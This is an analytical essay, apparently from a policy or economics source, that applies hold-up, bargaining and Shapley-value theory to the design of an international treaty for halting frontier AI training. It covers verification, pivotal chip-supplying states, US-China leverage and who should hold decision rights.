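The verification adds 50, but A keeps only 25 of it because the payment to B rises by 25. A would be 5 worse off, so it does not invest, and a joint gain of 20 is lost. With an even split, A will prepare only when the benefit is at least twice the cost. A tougher negotiator that kept more than 60% of the surplus would make this investment, but Grossman and Hart note that their results hold for many divisions other than 50:50.

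### Which preparations suffer most

Hold-up discourages some preparations much more than others. If an investment adds v to the value of a halt and u to the investor's disagreement payoff, the investor keeps (v + u)/2. Grossman and Hart derive the general result that each side gives 50% weight to what its investment would be worth if talks failed, even though talks never fail in their model.

Suppose A's verification equipment would also be worth 20 as an ordinary intelligence tool if there were no halt. A then keeps (50 + 20)/2 = 35. The equipment costs 30, so A buys it. States that expect hold-up will therefore favour satellites and spies over inspection systems that need the other side's help, just as a power company that expects hold-up will build its plant between several mines rather than beside one.

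Disclosure has the opposite problem. If A tells B where its chips are, a halt becomes easier to verify, but A also becomes easier to attack or sabotage if no halt follows. Disclosure that adds 50 to the value of the halt and takes 10 from A's disagreement payoff gains A only 20. Restraint before activation has a similar effect, because a state that delays a training run will be further behind if the talks collapse. Disclosure and restraint are among the most useful things a state could do during the standby period, and hold-up discourages them most.

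States may also spend money just to bargain better. Klein and colleagues mention a publisher who pays for standby printing facilities that would otherwise not be worth having. If B spends 8 on a hidden stock of chips that raises its disagreement payoff from 40 to 60, the surplus falls to 80 and B ends up with 100, or 92 after the expense. B is 2 better off and A is 10 worse off, while the halt is worth no more than before.

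### What moves value and what destroys it

H includes the 20 that A and B lose when A declines to build the verification system and the 8 that B wastes on chips. It excludes the payment of 30 from A to B because that is only a transfer.

Expected hold-up can also stop a state from signing. Suppose the treaty makes the verification system a condition of membership. State A expects 65 if it joins and 70 if it stays out and bargains for a halt from scratch when the crisis comes, so it stays out, although joining would have raised the joint result from 160 to 180.

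Hart accepts that an upfront payment solves the problem when the parties can write the investment into the contract. Here, B could pay A 10 at signing, leaving A with 75 and B with 105. The hold-up argument therefore applies only to preparations that the parties can't define or check. A treaty can require an inspection centre with 200 staff, but it is much harder to require a state to be candid about its secret data centres or to send its best engineers as inspectors. How much of H comes from missing investment depends on how much of the useful preparation can't be defined or checked, and nobody has measured that.

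### Why the calmer state gets more

In the example, A's disagreement payoff is lower than B's. One reason could be that A thinks uncontrolled training is likely to end in disaster while B expects it to turn out fairly well. Rearranging the equal-split formula shows what this belief is worth. If V is the total value of the halt, and d is each state's disagreement payoff, A receives

V/2 + (d of A − d of B)/2.

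Each state starts with 80, half of the total, and the state with the lower disagreement payoff gives up half the difference between the two disagreement payoffs. A gets 80 − 10 = 70. If A were as calm as B, with a disagreement payoff of 40, both would get 80 and A would pay only 20. If A became more frightened and its disagreement payoff fell to −20, A would get 50 and pay 50.

B can win concessions even if it is badly wrong about the danger, as long as A is convinced that B would let training continue. This gives a government an unpleasant incentive before a negotiation, because research showing that its own models are dangerous weakens its bargaining position if the other side learns that the government believes the research.

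A state can also try to worsen its rival's position. Nash (1950) rules this out by assuming that neither party can affect the other without consent, which is plainly false of two states training dangerous AI. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extends the theory to include threats. Suppose B threatens to speed up its training if talks fail, which would reduce A's disagreement payoff by 20 and B's own by 5. If A is sure that B would carry out the threat, B gets 80 + (35 − 0)/2 = 97.5 instead of 90, because the threat would hurt A more than B. But it also makes a breakdown worse for both states.

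### Bluffing and delay

The example has so far assumed that each state knows how frightened the other is, but a government can see only its own secret test results and risk assessments, not its rival's. Suppose A does not know whether B is calm, with a disagreement payoff of 40, or frightened, with a payoff of 0. A would pay a calm B 30, as before. If B is frightened, A would pay it 10, because the surplus is then 140, which leaves A with 90 and B with 70. A frightened B can therefore gain 20 by passing as calm. Since every B has a reason to say it is calm, A learns nothing when B says so.

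B can prove that it is calm by waiting. Suppose a calm B loses 5 for each week of delay and a frightened B loses 12, because a frightened government thinks each week of training brings a serious risk. A one-week stand-off doesn't prove that B is calm, since a frightened B would also accept a loss of 12 to gain 20. After two weeks, a frightened B would have lost 24, more than the 20 it could gain by bluffing, while a calm B has lost only 10. A now believes B and pays the 30. They could have signed the same terms on the first day and avoided two more weeks of training.

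The reasoning resembles that of *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), which argues that there are nearly always settlements both sides would prefer to fighting, but that states can miss them because they have private information about their capabilities and resolve and a motive to misrepresent it. Fearon was writing about war, so applying the argument to delay in a halt negotiation is an inference. It is a fairly small one, because a state that lets dangerous training continue, like a state that fights, shows its resolve by accepting the risk of harm.

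A could avoid the stand-off by immediately offering B 30, whether or not B is frightened. A would keep 70, well above its disagreement payoff of 20. But A is tempted to offer only 10, hoping that B is frightened and will accept. Writing the payment into the treaty would remove that temptation, provided that nobody reopened it.

Negotiations are harder when the states are not sure that a halt benefits both of them. Schmitz describes a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of a good. In general, no bargaining procedure that both would join voluntarily leads to a trade every time one is worthwhile. The theorem assumes that the parties already have their private information when they first meet. States that sign a standby treaty years ahead don't yet know how frightened they will be, so the theorem does not rule out their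 agreeing on an efficient procedure when they sign. It applies much more directly to a term for which they have arranged no procedure.

### When disaster threatens everyone

Even a severe shared danger leaves the terms of the deal unchanged if it lowers both governments' disagreement payoffs equally. Suppose both governments conclude from new evidence that continued training would be 50 worse for each of them than they had thought. The disagreement payoffs fall to −30 for A and −10 for B, and the surplus rises from 100 to 200. A now gets −30 + 100 = 70 and B gets −10 + 100 = 90, the same as before, and A still pays 30. The equal-split formula depends on the difference between the disagreement payoffs, which the evidence did not change.

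If the news frightens A more than B, the price rises. For example, if A's payoff falls by 50 and B's by only 10, A pays 50. If the news frightens B more, the price falls. So shared danger makes failure far worse without necessarily lowering the price of the pivotal state's agreement. It may still shorten the talks, because a frightened state loses more by holding out, and this could be its most useful effect.

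A worse default might even encourage preparation, according to Che and Sákovics (2019), in *To trade, or not to trade, that is the question*. They drop the usual assumption that investment ends before bargaining begins, and let one party invest between rounds of talks. After each failed round, the talks may collapse for good. Suppose A has not built its verification system when the talks open, and B expects A to build it before the next round. B will hold out for some of the value the system will add. A therefore gains less by delaying and may as well build it now.

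Under their model, A gets 65 in the two-state example if it invests. If it does not, it expects 70 − 15δ, where δ is the chance that talks continue after a failed round. This formula holds as long as δ is low enough for the states to settle without waiting for A to invest. Investing is therefore a stable choice whenever δ is above one third, including at values high enough that the states would rather wait. The conventional result, in which A does not invest, is the case where δ is zero.

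Che and Sákovics find that when talks are likely to continue, the main obstacle to investment can be a party's option of walking away, and that lower joint disagreement payoffs then help by making that option less attractive. The timing is doubtful for a halt, because a state can offer another concession between two rounds of crisis talks but can't design an inspection method and train several hundred people to use it. The older, more pessimistic model is probably the better guide for preparations that take years.

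### The shrinking time to respond

All of these calculations treat the crisis as a single moment, but a halt would last for months or years, and the states' positions would change during it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two states could sustain a pause, and therefore how much time there would be for a dispute. It does not model hold-up, since its states do not invest in the treaty beforehand, renegotiate it or pay each other.

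The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop trying to make their AI more capable but continue their safety research. The follower could cheat by secretly resuming, but it would need 12 months to catch up. This is because 81% of its progress would at first come from diffusion, the spread of the leader's ideas, which slows as the gap closes.

But neither side stops acquiring chips, and Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later has more computers to cheat with. After one year of compliance it would need only 8.61 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.74, even though the visible gap between the two states has not changed. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme within that time.

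Gan gives each state a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats undetected, and 1.0 if both race or if it cheats and is caught in time. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. At that low threshold, a state that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time.

If monitors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of discovery within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For this chance to reach 32%, mw must be at least 0.383, so a shorter window needs more intensive monitoring. Monitoring reduces each state's payoff by 27m. Neither state will accept a reduction greater than 1.5, its gain from cooperating instead of racing, so m can't exceed 1.5/27 = 0.0556. The shortest window in which monitoring acceptable to both states can deter cheating is then 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months,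 which Gan calls the critical window.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring rate needed (m) | Payoff from complying, after monitoring costs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

A race is worth 1.0, so cooperation is worthwhile at month 18 but not at month 24. The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the states could still deter cheating, but it would no longer be worth the expense. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains supportable through month 31.8. The model stops there because a cheat could no longer catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation is never supportable, because the catch-up time would need to be 13.79 months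 and it starts at only 12.

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost. Small changes to these assumptions affect the results a lot. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so the agreement could not begin at the original monitoring cost. If chips keep accumulating during a pause, the time to respond to cheating gets shorter, and this result is more reliable than any of the dates.

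### What the clock means for an open term

The model assumes at first that the leader can restart the moment it discovers cheating. If restarting takes one month, the last date at which cooperation can be supported moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8. If it takes two months, that date moves to month 10.9. A dispute over a missing term could cause the same delay. If the treaty does not say what counts as a violation, and the leader feels obliged to spend a month settling that with the follower before it restarts, the talks would shorten the life of the agreement by about four months.

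Fear of a race weakens a state's position here too. The leader deters cheating by threatening to restart training. With the payoffs above it would carry out that threat, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting while the follower advances is worth 0.6. Gan also tries much higher risks, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both states race from the start. The leader would then rather wait than race, so its threat is not believable and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and cooperation can be sustained only from then until month 10.4.

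Adding a payment to Gan's formulas, which do not include one, connects the time limit on cooperation to hold-up. Suppose the leader pays the follower 0.2 for as long as both comply. The follower then has less reason to cheat, and because its catch-up time sets the limit, cooperation lasts until about month 26 instead of month 18.9. Up to a point, giving the follower a share of the gains helps the treaty last.

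If the follower uses an open term to demand 0.3, the leader's gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to 1.2, and the leader becomes the state most tempted to cheat. Deterring it would require a window of 13.6 months, but Gan allows only 12. Cooperation then fails from the first day, so a payment that seems only to shift surplus from one state to the other can destroy all of it.

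## Which states could block a halt

A real halt would involve more than two states, and some would matter much more than others. We could measure how pivotal a state is by the share of a halt's value that would be lost if that state stayed out and everyone else joined. A state is essential if all of the value would be lost, and it has little bargaining power if hardly any would be.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, suggests that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. By these estimates, a pause without China would gain about three quarters less time. All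 the other states together could ruin a halt meant to last ten years, though they hardly matter to a six-month pause.

People disagree about how much power China has to block a halt. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect the United States to lose the AI race if it slows down misjudge China's capabilities. If Vagle is right, the United States could pause alone for longer than six months, and China could demand less in return for joining a halt.

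### Sharing 120 among three states

The Shapley value is a way to divide the gains from a halt among the states, based on losses of this kind. A state's Shapley value is the average value it adds when it joins the halt, taken over all the possible orders in which the states could join one at a time.

Suppose A and B own most of the world's AI chips, and C makes the equipment needed to produce more. A halt that includes all three is worth 120 more than no halt. If all three are essential, the first two to join add nothing and the last adds the full 120. Each state joins last in two of the six possible orders, so each adds 40 on average and gets that as its share.

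Now suppose that A and B could secure 90 without C, while no other pair could secure anything.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, B, C | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 55 | 55 | 10 |

C's share falls from 40 to 10, while A and B get 55 each. In both cases C receives a third of the value the halt would lose without C. If C's absence reduced that value by only 6, C would get 2.

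Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, use the Shapley value to work out who should own assets that other people depend on. In their example, a chef could spend 100 on learning a cuisine for cruises on a luxury yacht. The skill would be worth 240 to a tycoon, the only possible customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to reach agreement with both the skipper and the tycoon. The chef then expects a third of the 240, or 80, which is less than the training would cost, and so doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef needs to reach agreement only with the tycoon, because the skipper is easy to replace. The chef then expects half, or 120, and learns the cuisine.

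Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Hart, Nobel Laureate* (2016) uses the example of a skipper whose only power came from owning the boat to show that inessential people should not be able to block the creation of value. A treaty that requires every party's consent for activation can accidentally give a state with no chips and no chip factories the same power to block a halt as the United States.

Each additional essential state also makes preparation less attractive. Suppose a halt needs n states, and one of them invests in preparation that adds g to the value of the full halt. The investor joins last in 1/n of the possible orders, so it recovers g/n and will invest only if g is more than n times the cost. If the preparation costs 30 and adds 120, the investor recovers 60 with two essential states, 40 with three and 30 with four. With five it recovers 24 and loses money. But if A invests and the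 preparation is worth just as much without C, A recovers half, because it no longer needs C's agreement.

### The advantage of joining last

The Shapley value is a modelling choice, as VoxEU notes. Hart and Moore do describe a procedure that leads to it, in which people stand in a random line and each makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the next. But states can choose when to negotiate, and each would rather go last, so their order would not be random.

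Take the case where all three are essential, and suppose A and B have already committed themselves and bargain as a bloc. C now faces a single opponent and can expect half of the 120. It gets 60 instead of 40, and A and B are left with 30 each. But A and B can see this coming and would like to be last themselves. If all three wait for the others to commit, there is no halt, even though all of them want one. This is the holdout problem. (Russia had this kind of leverage over the Kyoto Protocol on climate change after the United States rejected it.)

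The reward for waiting grows with the number of essential states. With five, the average share is 24, but the last state to join a bloc of four could still get 60. The reward shrinks quickly when the others can do without the last state. If A and B can secure 90 without C, C can expect at most 15 by joining last, which is half of the 30 it adds, compared with an average share of 10. A holdout therefore differs from a free rider, which is happy for the others to go ahead without it.

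### Where the installed chips are

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) gives the most complete recent count of data centres, measured by electrical power. The figures below come from that paper, and the shares are calculated from them.

| Region | Capacity, 2026 (gigawatts) | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States | 56 | 50% |
| China | over 24 | 22% |
| Rest of Asia-Pacific | about 15 | 14% |
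| Europe, Middle East and Africa | about 14 | 13% |
| Latin America | about 2 | 2% |

The count covers data centres of every kind, and it probably overstates China's computing power because China's chips do less work for each unit of electricity. Cottier and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, studied one Chinese site in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power Huawei's buildings at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, can use, then worked out which chips Huawei had available to fill the buildings. They estimate that the site has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI data centres, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

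The gap extends beyond one site. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips, each with roughly 0.76 times the computing power of an H100. Together, they would supply only about 60% as much as Colossus 2. China also has Nvidia chips, but nobody outside the country knows how many. Testimony that the Hudson Institute published in June 2026 cites smuggling and loopholes in export controls as signs that "vast quantities" of advanced American AI technology have reached the country.

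China has enough computing power to block a halt. Horinger has about a fourteenth of the computing power of Colossus 2, which is a serious handicap in a race but enough to break a fixed training threshold. The training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP described at the start would take about three days on all of Colossus 2. On all of Horinger, at the same efficiency per H100, it would take about 43 days, or 96 days at the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

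The handicap will probably grow. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that pace continues, the record will more than quadruple by early 2028, while Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will grow by about three quarters. China could then expect less from an uncontrolled race, which would lower its disagreement payoff but not its ability to exceed the threshold.

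More than a quarter of the capacity in the table lies outside both countries. An American company may own the chips in a foreign data centre, but the host government controls the building, the power supply and the border that inspectors have to cross. A host government that took over one site the size of Horinger could exceed a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks.

The United States has most influence over new hosts before it lets them import the chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips as leverage and giving better terms to partners such as India, Israel and Poland. Once a host has the chips, the United States can refuse to send more, but it can't switch off those already there unless they carry locks that it controls. Remote customers make control harder still. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked Washington to crack down on remote access to data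 centres outside China and on smuggling, according to Stan (2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

### Who controls the supply of new chips

The supply of new chips depends on a handful of companies. According to MIRI, American firms, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of them in a couple of plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs to etch extremely fine patterns with ultraviolet light. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Japanese companies supply many of the specialised chemicals and wafers, though Japan's leverage is harder to quantify.

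Even an advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate all this, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea are each essential to making chips, so any one of them can stop production by refusing to supply its part. A halt therefore doesn't depend on any particular one of them. If Taiwan stops making AI chips, it matters much less whether the Dutch keep selling machines. Suppose that in the example either of two suppliers, C or D, could add the extra 30 to what A and B secure by themselves. A supplier then adds value only if it joins after both A and B but before the other supplier, which happens in one in twelve of the possible orders. Each supplier gets 2.5, compared with the 10 that C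 got as the only one.

The suppliers are not perfect substitutes. TSMC could stop making chips within days, while a Dutch ban on new machines would leave the machines already in Taiwan running. None of the suppliers fully controls China's own production, which is small but growing. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Memory is the tightest constraint on that production. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, so South Korea's leverage over China is large now but shrinking fast.

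China is further behind in lithography. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, says China's new machines are not yet ready for production, but argues that American and allied companies are helping China develop them faster by continuing to service equipment there.

The United States could also offer China more chips as well as withhold them. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029. Other countries can't easily turn to China for chips instead, at least for now. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei had put its foreign sales on hold.

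China's strongest means of pressure over supply is its control of rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need. In autumn 2025 it restricted exports of them, which forced Washington to delay a major expansion of export controls as part of a one-year trade truce, The Wire China (2025) reported. The Asia Society estimates that duplicating even part of the supply chain for these and other critical minerals would take the US government many years and eventually cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But restrictions would affect the supply of AI chips slowly, because TSMC may have a very large stockpile, according to a discussion on ChinaTalk. They worked in 2025 because they threatened to damage the wider American economy.

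### The first weeks and the later years

Plans for a halt include both kinds of control. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on MIRI's draft, proposes that governments gather every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres and track production so that only those centres receive new chips. States could stop the production of new chips by watching a few suppliers. Checking what existing chips are doing is harder, and with today's chips inspectors need physical access.

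In the first weeks after activation, a halt depends almost entirely on the chips already installed. Gan assumes that the world's computing power would otherwise double every six months. At that rate, if no new chips arrived from the day of activation, the total would be only 11% lower after one month than it would have been, 75% lower after a year and 94% lower after two years. An export ban would have even less effect at first. Cottier and Bye, in their work on Horinger, assume that a chip goes into operation about four months after its sale, so a ban on sales might change nothing in the data centres until the fifth month.

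A supplier that refuses to help therefore does little harm to a short halt but a great deal to a long one. The Netherlands would have little leverage on the day of activation. It would have more during the standby period, when its exports help determine how many chips each state will have in the crisis, and again if the halt lasted for years. A state that hosts data centres, by contrast, could do the most damage in the first month, by letting a training run finish.

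### A coalition without everyone

MIRI argues that a coalition can maintain a halt without every state if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The members would stop dangerous training at home and deny outsiders both chips and chipmaking equipment. They would also monitor their own data centres so that outsiders could not rent computing power there. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually lose their value as they wore out and went out of date.

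Outsiders would have reasons to join. Members would get supervised computing power for useful applications, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. States that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services. If one of them came close to building superintelligence anyway, the coalition would move from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling the hardware.

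This would remove most of the potential holdouts. If 190 states were all essential, a state would prepare only when the joint gain was more than 190 times the cost. With five essential states, the multiple would be five. But those five could still hold out. MIRI calls it vital that the countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join, and its draft treaty relies on the United States and China to bring in other developers or suppress them. Finke similarly assumes that China and the NATO members sign and that the states left outside have much less capability, but not a negligible amount.

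The main objection to a halt without global coverage is that a single reckless outsider could cause the catastrophe, and would be catching up while the cautious states stood still. MIRI concedes that such a halt can't fully remove the risk. Researchers could move abroad, companies could quietly move their work there too, and outsiders could keep improving algorithms.

MIRI thinks a state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage. How many years depends heavily on the rate of progress. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in a little over three years. According to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, diesel generators could power 10,000 advanced chips on about one tank truck of fuel a day. Spies might notice the truck, but it is much easier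 to hide than the power lines of a small city. A ban on research inside the coalition should slow this progress, since most leading researchers work there. Still, a state outside the coalition that did not matter at activation could become pivotal a few years later.

The coalition might not be able to stop such a state by force. MIRI cites Iran and North Korea as examples of how the world deals with countries that pursue dangerous technology, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Suppression works best on a state that is weak, has few allies and can't retaliate, which rules out using it on China.

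### Threatening China with trade restrictions

So far China shows little sign of wanting a slowdown. In September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, dismissed the American debate about AI risk as "fear-mongering". People in China have also seen calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to stay ahead, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) take a similar view of Chinese interests, arguing that China will not agree to slow down if the deal puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The obvious targets are the chips and chipmaking equipment that China still gets from abroad.

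The threat is meant to lower China's disagreement payoff, as B's threat lowered A's in the two-state example. If China would lose 30 from throttling and the United States 10, an even split reduces China's price by half the difference, or 10. Figures from Epoch AI and the Council on Foreign Relations suggest the harm to China could be large.

The alternative would be to let China catch up before the halt. But Gan finds that an agreement between equals holds only if a state that cheated would need a lead at least as long as the critical window to gain a decisive advantage.

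The main objection to Salib and Goldstein's proposal is that China can retaliate. Suppose it responded by limiting rare earths, which raised the United States' potential loss from 10 to 40 and its own from 30 to 35. China's price would then rise by 2.5, and both countries would be far worse off if the talks failed. Something like this happened in 2025. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, describes Washington as "spooked" by the rare-earth controls. According to CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), the Trump administration then held back new export controls and sanctions, even in response to Chinese cyberespionage, for fear of upsetting the truce.

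In *The Burn and the Choke*, Camba (2026) expects American chip controls to outlast China's rare-earth controls. That may well be true over ten years, but the two governments would be bargaining over a period of months, so it matters more which would give way first. The United States gave way first in 2025, but its further restrictions on advanced chips in November 2026 suggest that it has since become less cautious.

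China may also be more willing to do without American chips than one would expect from the computing figures. In September 2025 its internet regulator again told Chinese companies to stop buying from Nvidia, as ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* noted. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter export controls make Chinese firms more dependent on their government and so more willing to follow its priorities in AI. If so, carrying out the threat to restrict chips would strengthen the Chinese AI effort it was meant to restrain.

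The threat can bring about a deal only if Beijing also believes that the restrictions will end if it signs. The United States will find that hard to promise while its own policy is unsettled. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a choice between trading the controls away in deals with China and enforcing them rigorously, and says a middle path is more likely.

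Throttling would also take months to reduce the number of chips running in China, while a training run can finish in weeks. The threat of throttling is therefore better suited to getting China to sign a standby treaty than to getting it to stop training once a crisis has begun.

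## Who decides what the treaty left open

So far the states have had to agree on an open term or go without it. The treaty could instead name someone to decide. Tirole describes a decision right as the right to choose from an allowed set of decisions, so drafters have to settle both who holds the right and which decisions the holder may make.

### Giving the right to the state that prepares

Grossman and Hart's rule gives the residual decision right to the party whose investment matters most. Hart explains the rule with a power plant and a coal mine. If the plant's owner buys the mine, the owner can order cleaner coal instead of paying whatever the mine charges for it, which makes it less risky to build the plant next door. But the mine's manager then needs the owner's permission to try a cheaper way of running the mine. The owner can demand a share of the savings in return, so the manager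 has less reason to look for them.

In the two-state example, a halt is worth 100 to A and 60 to B. Without one, A gets 20 and B gets 40. If they split the surplus from a halt evenly, A will not spend 30 on a verification system that raises the halt's value to A by 50, because half of that gain goes to B and A keeps only 25.

Suppose the treaty lets A decide how to share the costs, and A decides to pay B nothing. A then gets 100 without the verification system and 150 − 30 = 120 with it. A invests because it keeps the whole gain of 50, which is more than the 30 it spends.

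A could go further and make B give something up to take part, but B will stay only if A's choices leave it with more than 40. A can therefore take almost 20 from B, either in money or by choosing terms that are worse for B. If A tries to take 25, B would get only 35, so it will leave. Training will then continue, and A will end up with 20 − 30 = −10.

The rule has a drawback when B can prepare too. Suppose B could spend 12 on making its data centres easier to inspect. Its companies could then do more permitted work during a halt, which would make the halt worth 90 to B instead of 60. With an even split, B keeps 15 of the extra 30, so it invests. If A decides and can charge what it likes, A will take all 30, so B doesn't invest.

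| Who decides | A invests | B invests | Joint result |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Nobody (they bargain and split evenly) | No | Yes | 178 |
| B, without limits | No | Yes | 178 |
| A, without limits | Yes | No | 180 |
| A, but it can charge B at most 5 | Yes | Yes | 198 |

Giving A an unlimited right is only slightly better than leaving A and B to bargain, and would be worse if B's preparation added 35 instead of 30. Limiting what A can do with the right matters far more here than choosing who holds it. In practice the limit would not fully protect B, because A could obey a ceiling on payments and still harm B through its choice of inspectors or exceptions.

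The party with the right can also use it to save money in ways that hurt everyone else. Hart describes work with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny on private prisons, whose contracts cover food, hygiene and health care in detail but leave a lot open about the guards, so a company can hire cheap, unqualified ones. If a halt treaty let each state work out the details of inspection on its own territory, states would have the same temptation, and while some would find better methods, others would find ones that are merely less trouble.

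Hart adds that buying the mine would achieve little if its manager were indispensable, because the manager could then demand a huge salary for following orders. A's right to decide would likewise achieve little unless B has a reason to obey or A has some physical control over the chips, because B's own officials would have to carry out A's decisions in B's data centres.

### Control that shifts in an emergency

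The right to decide can belong to one party in good times and another in bad times. Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, study an entrepreneur with no money and a wealthy investor. The investor cares only about profit, but the entrepreneur also enjoys running the company and may want to keep it going when its assets would be worth more elsewhere. According to Hart, the best contract can leave the entrepreneur in charge while things go well and give the investor control when they go badly.

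Suppose finishing a training run is worth 30 to B. The run harms A by 10 in calm times and by 80 in an emergency, so B should finish it in calm times and stop it in an emergency. If the states could pay each other without loss, they would reach that result whoever had the right to decide. But Maggi (2011), in *Trade Agreements as Incomplete Contracts*, points out that governments have no efficient way to compensate each other. In trade, they usually do it by letting the injured country raise its own tariffs, which is wasteful.

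Suppose half of any compensation is lost in this way. If B always decides, A has to give up 60 in an emergency for B to receive the 30 it needs to agree to stop, which wastes 30. If A always decides, B has to give up 20 in calm times for A to receive the 10 it needs to let the run finish, which wastes 10. If B decides in calm times and A decides in an emergency, they waste nothing.

Venture capital contracts often shift control in this way, according to a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg that Hart cites. An investor may take over the board if earnings or net worth fall below a set level, even if the entrepreneur has broken no promise. A halt treaty could include the same feature, so that control would move to the most endangered states without anyone having to accuse a rival of cheating.

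The trigger for transferring control is hard to define. Accountants can check a company's earnings, but no comparable figure measures the danger from AI, and a state that would lose control in an emergency has a strong incentive to deny the emergency. Evidence that someone has trained a model above a certain size would be a cruder trigger but a more usable one. The theory is also less general than the example suggests, because Aghion and Bolton's main result needs an additional condition, as Vauhkonen (2002) shows in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*.

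### The influence of whoever knows most

A state or official with the right to decide may still just approve what somebody else proposes. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which depends on who has the information. A minister with formal authority over a training threshold who has an hour to decide, and has not read the test results, will probably sign whatever the technical staff recommend, which leaves real authority with the staff.

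According to Aghion and Tirole, how much real authority subordinates have depends partly on whether decisions are urgent, whether their superiors are overloaded and whether they have several superiors. All three conditions would be present in an AI crisis. Giving subordinates more real authority encourages initiative but reduces their superior's control. The technical staff of a halt treaty would work harder to find dangerous training runs if governments usually followed their advice, but governments would then have to accept some decisions they disliked.

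The staff would themselves depend on what developers and their governments chose to tell them. A state with the only full set of test results for its newest model has some real authority over any decision about that model, even without a vote.

### Majority or unanimity

Great powers are unlikely to let a rival decide alone, so a treaty would more plausibly let a group of states decide by vote. But an outvoted government can ignore the result. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2003; journal version 2006) ask which voting rule works best when no outside body can enforce the outcome. They want to explain why organisations such as NATO require unanimity when models that assume enforcement nearly always favour some kind of majority.

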